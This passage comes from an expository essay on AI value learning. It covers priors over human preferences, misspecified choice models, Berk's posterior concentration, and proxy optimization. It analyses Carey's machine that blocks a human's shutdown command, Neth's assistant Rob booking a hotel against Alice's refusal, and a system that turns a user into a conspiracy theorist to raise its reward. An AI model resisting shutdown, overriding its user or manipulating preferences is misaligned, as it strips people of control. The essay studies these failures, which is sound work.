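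Economists who study consumer choice have methods for estimating these distributions. In a *logit* model, each feature of an option has a weight, and the option's utility V is the weighted sum of its features. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to eⱽ, so raising an option's utility by one point makes it about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen relative to any other option. *Mixed logit* lets the weights vary from person to person and estimates their distribution. McFadden and Train, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that under mild conditions mixed logit can approximate arbitrarily closely any model in which people maximize a partly random utility. They also give a test of whether the assumed distribution of weights is adequate.

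*Mixed Logit Models*, a set of teaching slides, describes a Californian survey in which 361 customers chose between electricity suppliers in 8 to 12 situations each. The suppliers differed in price, contract length, whether they were local or well known, and whether their rates changed with the time of day or the season. The model assumes that the weights customers give to contract length and to a supplier being local or well known are normally distributed across customers. An assistant that chose electricity suppliers could use the estimated distributions as its value prior for a new customer.

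Observing several choices from each person helps researchers separate differences between people from randomness within each person. Suppose 48% of travellers choose the new restaurant. Under the assistant's choice model, we would see this if one in five valued novelty. We would also see it if all travellers were alike and each had a 48% chance of choosing the new restaurant. If each traveller chooses twice, 25.6% of travellers in the mixed population would pick the new restaurant both times, compared with 23.0% in the uniform one. A researcher would need more than a thousand travellers to detect this difference reliably.

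The estimate also depends on the choice model. If rest-lovers really choose new restaurants 45% of the time instead of 40%, the same 48% would mean that only about one traveller in twelve values novelty. The researcher has to choose the shape of the distribution too. Choice Modelling Academy's *Mixed Logit* (2025) uses a lognormal distribution, with its sign reversed, for the weights on waiting time and cost, so nobody in the model likes waiting or paying more, whereas some people would under a normal distribution. This restriction is sensible, but the researcher imposes it on the support of the prior before fitting the model.

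Choice Modelling Academy points out that the researcher knows only the distribution, not where each person is on it. *Hierarchical Bayes* methods estimate the distribution and each person's position together by putting a second prior over the population distribution, as Senn advised. With data on many people, the second prior usually matters much less than the first would have alone.

A developer could use the same structure for a *reward model*, which learns from people's comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. Where users disagree, the scores from a single reward model for all of them have to be a compromise. A reward model with a distribution over kinds of user could start from the population's preferences and adjust towards those of the individual user.

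### Where the frequencies run out

Every traveller belongs to many groups, and how common a value is differs between them. Suppose a company has served 100 travellers, of whom 20 value novelty, including 12 of the 30 who are under thirty and 8 of the 70 who are older. For a new traveller aged 25, 0.2 is the right frequency for travellers in general, and 0.4 is right for young travellers. After the traveller tries two new restaurants, an assistant that started at 0.2 still books the lake, while one that started at 0.4 reaches 0.73 and books the trek.

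Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A narrower group usually leads to better bookings if the designer knows its frequencies, so she has a good reason to prefer 0.4. But she may have served only three young teachers who travel alone, and she can infer little about the next one from their tastes. The narrowest group contains only the traveller herself, and its frequency is either 0 or 1. The designer could use a hierarchical model to balance narrow groups against large ones, but she would still have to choose which features of a traveller to include. A frequency is therefore correct only relative to a description of the person.

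Frequencies also come from choices that people have faced. The electricity survey shows how customers trade price against contract length within the range on offer. Predicting what they would think of a fifty-year contract means extrapolating the formula well beyond the data.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related limit on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function (a score for each step of an activity) from the way someone acts. Even with unlimited data and the right choice model, the standard methods can't guarantee that the learned reward function will lead to the right behaviour when actions have different consequences. Several reward functions can fit everything the person did in the old environment but make different actions optimal in the new one. A powerful machine will often face this problem because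 it can do things that no person has ever had the option of doing.

The idea of a frequency fits even less well when the assistant serves everyone at once. Suppose it has to book a single holiday for all 100 travellers. The trek is worth 200 in total and the lake 600. Dividing by 100 gives the same averages as a prior of 0.2, even though the assistant may know exactly what every traveller wants. The weights 0.2 and 0.8 now represent how much each group counts, so more evidence will never move them to 0 or 1.

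Counting each person equally is an ethical decision, and no survey can show that it is correct. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also notes that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. And if there is a single right account of what humanity values, a prior over possible accounts can't be based on how often each one is right, because nobody has a sample of other humanities.

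### One true hypothesis and a spread-out prior

On the second version of the hope, facts about each person's mind set the standard. Suppose some fact about a traveller's actual or idealized values makes it true that she cares most about rest (hypothesis 2). Then a credence that she cares most about novelty is more accurate the closer it is to zero.

Statisticians measure accuracy with *proper scoring rules*, which are penalties designed so that a person minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her real credence. A common one is the squared difference between the credence and the truth, where a true hypothesis counts as 1 and a false one as 0.

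| Credence in novelty | Penalty for this traveller, who wants rest | Average penalty if one traveller in five wants novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Certainty scores best for this traveller, even though a credence of 0.2 scores best across the population. The same holds for every proper scoring rule, because under such a rule someone who is certain that the traveller wants rest expects the lowest penalty from reporting that certainty. If she is right, she receives the penalty she expected.

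A fact about one mind can therefore make a hypothesis true and one prior more accurate than another, but it can't make a spread-out prior correct. If a designer knows only the frequency, her evidence may still justify a credence of 0.2.

Even if the traveller cares about both novelty and rest, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the most accurate prior still gives a probability of one to a single hypothesis, that she has those weights. The trek is then worth 3 to her and the lake 6, and an assistant with a 0.3 credence in novelty would calculate the same values. But after three new restaurants, that assistant raises its credence to 0.77 and books the trek, while an assistant that is certain of her weights correctly books the lake.

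### Behaviour that fits any values

If the only fully correct prior is certainty in the truth, a designer might try to make the prior irrelevant by letting the machine observe people until it knows what they value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that observing behaviour alone can't reveal what people value. They explain behaviour with a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a way of acting. The planner contains all of a person's skill, mistakes and biases, so it serves as the choice model.

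They assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. Even then, every reward function fits her behaviour when combined with some planner. The proof is a single step, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour the machine observed. For a traveller who has always picked the lake over the trek, the possible explanations include these:

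| What she values | How she chooses | What a machine that believes this would book |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | She picks the better holiday | Lake |
| Novelty | She picks the worse holiday | Trek |
| Neither | She picks lakes out of habit | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a simplicity prior doesn't help. Any explanation of the traveller's behaviour is enough to calculate that behaviour, and a short program can then convert the behaviour into a useless explanation, such as that she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does. So such useless explanations are always among the simplest. The explanation with reversed values is also about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds a minus sign to the values and another to the planner. A specially chosen language could still favour the sensible explanation, but the argument holds for any language that can express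 these basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the useless ones, because it has to include detailed information about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They give informal arguments for the conjecture but don't prove it. Their result about reversed values doesn't depend on the conjecture, and that result is enough to stop a simplicity prior from distinguishing a person's values from their exact opposite.

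*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay by one of the paper's authors, compares this with physics. Suppose invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the odds between the angel theory and Einstein's, but this is harmless because both make the same predictions. Value hypotheses that predict the same behaviour also keep their prior odds forever, but a machine that maximizes one may act very differently from a machine that maximizes another. A comment on the essay gives the examples of a machine deciding that a coffee drinker would really prefer to drink less, or that someone who has never tried heroin is making a mistake, because she would want more of it if she did.

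Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to the first explanation in the table and 0.3 to the second. It books the lake, which has a utility of 6, over the trek, which has an expected utility of 3. A second assistant gives the explanations probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, so it books the trek, which then has an expected utility of 6.5. The second assistant's probabilities won't change even if it watches the traveller choose lakes for the rest of her life.

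A defender of the second version could reply that it appeals to facts about minds, whereas the theorem is about behaviour. Somebody who works out which holiday she would enjoy and then picks the other presumably thinks differently from somebody who picks the one she would enjoy. Knowing how she makes decisions might rule out the second explanation. This seems right, but the designer would still need to say which brain processes count as valuing something and which count as making a mistake.

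Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative assumptions*. People often agree about when somebody is behaving irrationally, so they must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a small set might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. But people don't share all of them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants in a study of a well-known puzzle about risk disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the facts about what the traveller values may differ from one set of assumptions to another.

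### How wrong the choice model can be

Skalse and Abate work out which errors a roughly right choice model can contain before the machine learns the wrong reward function. In their setup, a person acts on her true reward function according to one choice model, while the machine assumes another and finds a reward function that would explain her behaviour under that assumption. They ask whether, with unlimited data, this function has the same best policies as the true one, where a policy is a complete rule for how to act. A stricter test is whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

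| Assumed choice model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None |
| Better actions are exponentially more likely (*Boltzmann rationality*) | Any, if people take the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only errors about how random people are |
| People maximize reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably (*maximal causal entropy*) | A class with no simple description | Only errors about the size of the bonus |

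Boltzmann rationality therefore tolerates many kinds of error if the machine needs only the best policy for a single reward function. A machine that maximizes a mixture also needs to know how much better the lake is than the trek under each hypothesis, and this can differ between reward functions with the same best policy. Preserving the whole ranking fixes these differences except for their unit, but the one error that Boltzmann rationality tolerates under this stricter test changes the unit. If the assistant assumes the traveller chooses twice as randomly as she does, it will infer utility differences twice as large as they really are. In the original holiday example, doubling the scale of one hypothesis was enough to change the booking.

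None of the three models is robust to an error about how much people discount the future or about what their actions lead to. Suppose somebody halves the value of anything she has to wait a day for. She takes a treat worth 6 today over one worth 10 tomorrow, because tomorrow's is worth only 5 to her now. A machine that assumes she doesn't discount will infer that she likes the first treat more, and will give her that one even when both are available today. Skalse and Abate note that the result is about learning the best policies exactly, and that a nearly correct discount rate will presumably lead to nearly correct policies.

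They also consider how a known prior could help. Suppose the true reward function has a 95% chance of being in some set of likely functions, and the machine always chooses a function from that set if one fits. The choice model then only has to tolerate errors for functions in the set, and the machine will be right with at least 95% probability. A good prior can make up for some faults in the choice model, but only if the 95% figure is correct. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that removing all error from these models is unrealistic, except possibly in very narrow domains.

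Hong and colleagues study how much harm a small error in the model of human behaviour can do. They first prove that when actions vary continuously, as when a pilot chooses how much power to use, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but from whose behaviour the machine infers a badly wrong reward. The squared error in that reward is more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing her probabilities at exactly the actions in the data. These changes are too narrow to affect her overall behaviour much, but they determine which reward function seems to explain the data best. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since there is no reason for a real person's quirks to coincide with the actions someone happened to record.

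They then prove that if behaviour depends on the reward in a sufficiently regular way, the average squared error is at most proportional to the error in the choice model. Roughly, the condition is that once raising the reward for chocolate has made somebody less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, though the paper gives a simple navigation problem that violates it.

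For short-sighted people, the paper bounds the error in the choice model by a multiple of the error in the discount factor, which is the value of a reward one step away as a fraction of its value now. The multiple can be so large that the bound rules out very little. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.99 in the model and 0.98 in reality, the bound is 500, measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect model.

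The experiments are more reassuring than this formula. Some used small grids in which a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer, less valuable square. She either underestimated how often she would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. Others used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, in which the machine had to infer where the landing pad was. The simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly. In all these cases, small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

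The team also recorded ten real people playing a version of Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the team shifted the machine's choice model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the machine's estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved.

This is good evidence that a choice model doesn't have to be perfect. But the unknown reward in each experiment was a single number that the researchers had set themselves, so they could measure the machine's error. They also assumed that only one reward function would best explain the data under the right choice model, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. The two results are compatible, because assuming that a person always picks the worse option is a very large error in the choice model, and small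 errors may well be harmless. But a designer who can observe only behaviour can't tell whether her own error is small.

### Values that change or take shape when someone asks

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what the traveller values before anyone asks her. But asking her may produce the answer, as it may with a designer's credences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

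Suppose the traveller says she prefers novelty if the assistant mentions the trek first, and rest if it mentions the lake first. If the order is random, a credence of 0.5 that she will say "novelty" is correct as a prediction of her answer, but there may be no further fact about her values for it to be correct about. The designer could add a hypothesis that her values depend on the context. It might be true, but the assistant still wouldn't know which context to use when booking. Not every preference is this unstable. Somebody terrified of heights will probably say so whichever holiday the assistant mentions first.

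Preferences can also change over time, and a machine can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who wants his AI system never to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see nothing else. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps.

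Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every set of values the person could come to have. Even if the designer knows both of Bob's reward functions and exactly what would move him from one to the other, she still has to decide which one counts. She can't make that decision from the numbers alone, because Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. They compare eight objectives for a machine and find a fault in each.

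| Objective | Whose values count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The machine can gain by changing people |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections to the machine's influence count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It may lock in values that she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the machine | The machine can't help her to improve on them |
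| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the machine | The machine may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The machine is less capable and may still influence her |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unambiguous desirability | All the sets she could come to have, each of which must rate the machine no worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

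Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose values count when someone changes. But the machine's influence on people's values also makes it harder to judge a prior by how common those values are. Suppose an assistant starts with a prior of 0.8 for novelty and books treks for everyone, which turns many rest-lovers into novelty-lovers. A later survey might find that 80% of travellers value novelty, and the designer would see nothing wrong with her prior. She could compare the prior with a survey from before the assistant arrived, but she would need a reason to give priority to people's earlier values.

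Armstrong has questioned whether an AI resolves uncertainty when it learns values. He imagines a system that learns from human examples to separate acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones, much as an image classifier learns to separate cats from dogs. The system may draw a boundary that no human knew or could have known. Armstrong thinks it would be constructing its own concept rather than reducing human uncertainty. He also thinks some fuzziness would remain even for someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains.

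A critic replied that if people do have definite values, a machine that kept optimizing for a fuzzy version of them could waste astronomical resources. Armstrong is willing to accept that waste, partly because he thinks human values have diminishing returns. If he is right that the boundary is fuzzy, a probability of 0.6 that some borderline world is acceptable doesn't describe a hidden fact. Two systems could agree with every human example and disagree about that world, and no further fact about human psychology would show that either was mistaken.

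## What happens when the true values are missing from the hypotheses

If people's values are fuzzy, there may be no true hypothesis for a designer to include. But people often have definite values, and the designer can fail to think of them. For example, a traveller may care most about company while her assistant only weighs novelty against rest.

### The closed-world assumption

Let h\* be the true value hypothesis combined with the correct choice model. The closed-world assumption is that the prior gives h\* a weight w above zero.

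This assumption limits how badly the agent can predict. Suppose the agent states a probability before each of the person's choices and receives a penalty of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to what she then did. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the penalty for giving 50% to something that happens. Over a whole series of choices e, the penalties add up to log₂(1/P(e)), where P(e) = Σᵢ pᵢ P(e | hᵢ) is the probability the agent gave to the series in advance. One term in that sum belongs to the true hypothesis, and no term is negative, so

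P(e) ≥ w P(e | h\*)

and therefore

log₂(1/P(e)) ≤ log₂(1/P(e | h\*)) + log₂(1/w)

If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the agent's total penalty exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however many choices it predicts. That limit is about 2.3 bits for a starting weight of 0.2 and 20 bits for a starting weight of one in a million. The exact weights therefore matter little for prediction, as long as the true hypothesis has a nonzero weight.

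Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that this limit doesn't require h\* to be true. The same proof works for any hypothesis in the support, so we can think of the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts more as they predict better. An agent without the true hypothesis will still predict nearly as well as its best expert. Under the closed-world assumption, one of the experts is also right, and nobody can predict better on average than that expert.

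Neither version limits how badly the agent acts, because the bound is in bits and doesn't include utilities. If the choice model depends only on how people rank gambles, multiplying every utility by a thousand leaves the agent's predictions unchanged but makes the loss from a bad decision a thousand times larger. An agent can even predict perfectly and still always act badly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a machine that can't tell a better action from a worse one and treats them as a single action. It correctly predicts that a person will perform "the action" every time, but when it acts itself, it always performs the worse one.

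Good prediction is not known to guarantee good action, even for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a computer could simulate, so its predictions are nearly as good as those of any predictor that a computer could run. But Demski and Garrabrant report that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that the true environment is one that AIXI gives weight to. One proof assumes that the environment is drawn from AIXI's own prior, which makes the result little more than a restatement of AIXI's definition. Another shows only that a partly random version of AIXI acts well in the long run.

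Demski's doubt that an agent can hold an exact model of the world applies to h\* too. A person's values might be simple enough to write down in full, but h\* also includes how she gets from her values to her choices, which could depend on almost anything in her brain or surroundings. One problem that Demski and Garrabrant list is that an agent without the true hypothesis can make bad estimates of quantities it infers but never observes. A person's values are such a quantity.

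### Certainty in the nearest wrong hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no hypothesis is true, the posterior ends up, under certain conditions, confined to a particular set of hypotheses. If that set contains more than one, the posterior may keep shifting among them indefinitely. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a more general result, that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the true process. This divergence is the average extra penalty per observation for predicting with the hypothesis instead of the truth.

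Suppose a traveller chooses between a new restaurant and a familiar one every evening. In the assistant's choice model, a novelty-lover now picks the new one on 70% of evenings and a rest-lover on 30%. But this traveller cares about company, so she eats wherever her friends are going, which is the new restaurant on 45% of evenings.

The assistant multiplies its odds that she wants rest by 7/3 each time she picks the familiar restaurant, and divides them by 7/3 each time she picks the new one. In a typical run of 100 evenings, she picks the familiar restaurant 55 times and the new one 45 times. The ten extra familiar choices multiply the odds by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. If the assistant started at even odds, it is now more than 99.9% sure that she wants rest.

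The divergence from the truth is 0.072 bits per evening for the rest hypothesis and 0.194 for the novelty hypothesis, so the assistant has moved to the nearer one, as the theorem predicts. The bound on relative loss also holds, since the assistant's total loss never exceeds that of the rest hypothesis by more than one bit. But the rest hypothesis's loss exceeds that of the truth by about 7 bits after 100 evenings and 72 after 1,000, and this gap grows without limit.

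The nearer hypothesis is the one that better predicts where she eats, but it may not necessarily lead to better holidays. Suppose the trek is a group trip, worth 10 to someone who loves company, and the lake is a cabin for one, worth 2. An assistant that started with a 0.65 probability of novelty would have booked the trek before watching her. After 100 typical evenings, it books the lake, which it expects to be worth 6. She is 8 worse off than if it had booked without watching her.

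If her friends choose the new restaurant on exactly half of evenings, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, but the assistant does not stay undecided. Each evening acts like a fair coin toss that either multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3, and the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails tends to grow over time. The odds keep returning to even, but they spend a shrinking share of the time close to it.

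| Evenings observed | Typical odds on rest if the true rate is 45% | Chance of being over 95% sure of one hypothesis if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 34% |
| 100 | 4,800 to 1 | 76% |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁷ to 1 | 92% |

*likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) calls this Berk's paradox and compares the result to a fair coin flip. Across many repetitions, each hypothesis wins half the time, but in any one repetition the posterior usually puts nearly all its probability on one of them. Two assistants that watched the same traveller in different years could easily become certain of opposite hypotheses. Before seeing any evidence, both would have given a 50% chance that the traveller would choose the new restaurant, which was exactly the right probability.

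Adding more hypotheses doesn't help if they all share the same mistake. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) describes a statistician who considers every possible average for some measurements. This gives her infinitely many hypotheses, but they all assume that the variance is 1. The true average is 0 and the true variance is 2. As the data come in, she becomes certain of the right average but remains certain that the variance is 1, however widely the measurements scatter.

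The posterior doesn't show any of this, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* has an extreme example, adapted here to the assistant. Under one hypothesis, the traveller picks the new restaurant exactly 10% of the time. Under the other, she picks it at some rate below 10%, with all such rates equally likely. She then picks it fifty times in a row. The evidence favours the first hypothesis by 51 to 1, although neither is remotely believable.

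Statisticians disagree about whether such odds are still useful. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* rejects the popular view that they are appropriate only when one of the candidates is true, since they still measure how much better one model predicted the data than another. That is a good defence for a researcher who wants the better of two predictors. It doesn't help the assistant, which multiplies its posterior by utilities as if 4,800 to 1 were the odds that the traveller wants rest. (A researcher could compare the winning model's predictions with the data and see that it fits badly, but that check isn't part of Bayes' rule.)

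### When the machine has no reason to obey

In the Off-Switch Game, described earlier, a robot that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to let her switch it off. Carey shows that an error in the robot's hypotheses can remove that reason, so the user cannot rely on the off switch to protect her from errors in the prior.

In Carey's main example, a machine can take a risky action or a safe one. The human knows which of two equally likely cases holds, and the machine learns about the cases from the human's recommendations. The machine has a formula for the reward in each case. The formula is right in 90% of instances, but in the other 10% a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus.

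| | Risky action, case 0 | Risky action, case 1 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| Reward according to the faulty formula | 2 | 54 | 1 |

A machine with the faulty formula is still uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. But both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever probabilities it assigns to the two cases. There is a 5% chance that the formula is faulty and case 1 holds, so the loss of 50 in that situation lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human would do better on average without the machine.

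Letting the human order a shutdown after the risky action has begun changes nothing. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty machine's expected value for carrying on is at least 2. The theorem about the Off-Switch Game doesn't apply here, because it gives the robot a reason to wait only if the robot assigns some probability to the action being harmful. This machine's prior gives zero probability to the true reward of −50, and an order to stop can't change that.

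Carey next supposes that the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command. The human can then recommend the safe action and shut the machine down if it ignores her, and the average result is 0.9. However, if the faulty machine can find a way to keep the human from giving the command, it does so, and the average result is negative again. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve this. A large reward makes it shut down even when its formula is right. A reward that exactly replaces what it would have earned works if avoiding the command lowers the machine's total reward, but fails if avoiding it raises that total even slightly.

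Carey stipulates the 10% error rate, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are. Carey says an erroneous prior would cause the same problem as the typing mistake. The prior only needs to leave out every hypothesis on which carrying on is worse than stopping. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that the machine's obedience doesn't depend on the rest of its code being right.

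The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) raises a related problem in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* without assuming any error in the code. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. If she says no, Rob books nothing, which is worth 0. Rob assigns equal probability to every value from −10 to 90 for the hotel's worth to Alice, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth slightly more, 40.5, because she will refuse in the 10% of cases where the hotel would be bad for her.

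But Alice might misspeak, lie or deceive herself. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. The threshold depends heavily on Rob's prior.

| Rob's range for the hotel's worth | Booking without asking | Asking, if Alice is always right | Rate of misleading answers above which Rob won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
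| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

If the prior in the middle row is reasonable, so is Rob's decision. At an error rate of 2%, a refusal from Alice would probably be sincere, but the hotel would still be worth 2.8 on average, because it is worth much more in the few cases where she wanted it. Rob wouldn't do as she asked, though Neth notes that it would still gladly listen to her, since by its own calculations information is never harmful.

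In the bottom row, Rob's prior leaves out every hypothesis on which Alice would dislike the hotel. Rob can then explain a refusal only as a misleading answer, which is equally likely under every hypothesis it has, so Alice can refuse a hundred times without changing Rob's beliefs. Neth argues more broadly that the Off-Switch Game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a correct reward function. If deference depends on the prior, they need to specify a correct prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

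### A feature that nobody listed

A careful programmer could find a sign error, but the most common omission is probably a feature of the world that people care about and nobody thought to include. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens to such features when a machine optimizes hard for the others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world by L attributes, each with a lowest possible value. True utility increases with every attribute, but raising any attribute uses limited resources. The machine maximizes a *proxy*, a utility function that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and increases with each of those. It can take any path through the feasible states as long as the proxy eventually reaches its highest possible value. They prove that if the machine settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy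 is at its lowest possible value there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a missing attribute were still above its minimum in the final state, where the machine has raised the proxy as high as it can. The machine could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy further, which contradicts the assumption that it was already at its highest value. The argument works even if the proxy doesn't penalize the missing attribute, because the resources that sustain it can be used to raise the proxy.

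Their illustration is a system that ranks posts for a website. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of all four, and limited resources mean that their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers put only those two in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below 0. As the system raises revenue and engagement equally, and lowers the other two equally, total utility climbs to its maximum of 20, with every attribute at 5. The system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at 0, for a total of 14.1.

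The final state isn't necessarily bad. If a missing attribute adds little utility for the resources it uses, even a perfect optimizer of true utility might reduce it to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called *compactness*. Roughly, it requires that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds exactly when omissions can reduce true utility without limit. The machine will end up at or below any given level of true utility, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

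Given some technical assumptions, compactness holds if every attribute has diminishing returns relative to its cost. In Armstrong's example of the robot that kept visiting both squares, diminishing returns protected both of the values the robot knew about. But if a value is missing from the machine's list, diminishing returns make things worse, because each further loss of that value matters more while each further gain in the others matters less.

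Neth argues in the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Compactness holds, and the machine ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. True utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness is too weak to show that optimizing the proxy does harm, because the theorem only covers cases where beauty can fall much further than it can here.

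The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function that has a lowest value. With such a function, every state is at least that good, so no change can lead below that level. But we could squeeze x + y into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. Compactness would then fail, although the machine would do the same damage.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has some missing feature above its minimum. The machine's final state then can't have the highest true utility. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's world. The machine then leaves the world worse than it would have been if nobody had switched it on. In the example, Actual Balance holds for a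 world that starts with 3 of each feature and fails for one that starts with 2.

These conditions are easier to accept because they assume so little about the utility function. Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked, so it doesn't require a common scale. But once we know that the machine will reduce every missing feature to its minimum, Actual Balance comes close to assuming that this would be bad. The argument then depends on whether people's values contain features of this kind that designers are likely to miss. This is plausible, but the theorem can't establish it.

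The theorem also has limits that Neth's conditions don't remove. It describes where optimization ends but not how long it takes to get there, so a weak machine might do good for years before it does harm. It also assumes that the machine can always get more of a listed feature by giving up some of a missing one. If happiness brought beauty with it, and reducing beauty freed no resources, the machine would have no reason to reduce it. Neth warns against relying on such connections, because two features that usually occur together may stop doing so once a machine looks for the most efficient way to produce one of them.

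### When the theorem applies to a mixture

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences to future work and give their machine only one proxy. But a mixture of utility functions is itself a utility function, so we can ask when it counts as a proxy in their sense.

Suppose that no hypothesis in the support depends on beauty. Then changes in beauty don't affect any uᵢ or their weighted sum, whatever the weights are. If the weighted sum also always increases with some listed feature, the proof works as before, and an agent that settles in a final state leaves beauty at its minimum. Uncertainty about other values doesn't prevent this, even if the agent has a thousand hypotheses about the relative importance of health, happiness and freedom.

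Learning doesn't protect the agent either, because updating can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero. If people spend their weekends planting flowers, the agent has to explain this with the features it has. It may conclude that gardens make people happy, and keep them until it finds an easier source of happiness. It may also treat the planting as a mistake. By Berk's result, it can become almost certain of whichever wrong explanation fits best.

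The theorem no longer applies once a hypothesis with positive weight includes beauty, but the agent may still preserve none. In Neth's example, suppose the agent gives probability q to the true hypothesis, x + y, and the rest to the hypothesis that only happiness matters. The mixture is then x + qy.

| Probability that beauty matters | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
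| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.50 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

If the agent assigns a probability of at most about 0.053 to the hypothesis that beauty matters, it treats beauty as it would if that hypothesis were missing. If the world starts with 3 of each feature, that probability must be at least 0.25 for the agent to avoid making things worse. So even when the closed-world assumption holds and the prior includes the true hypothesis, the outcome can be as bad as if that hypothesis were missing.

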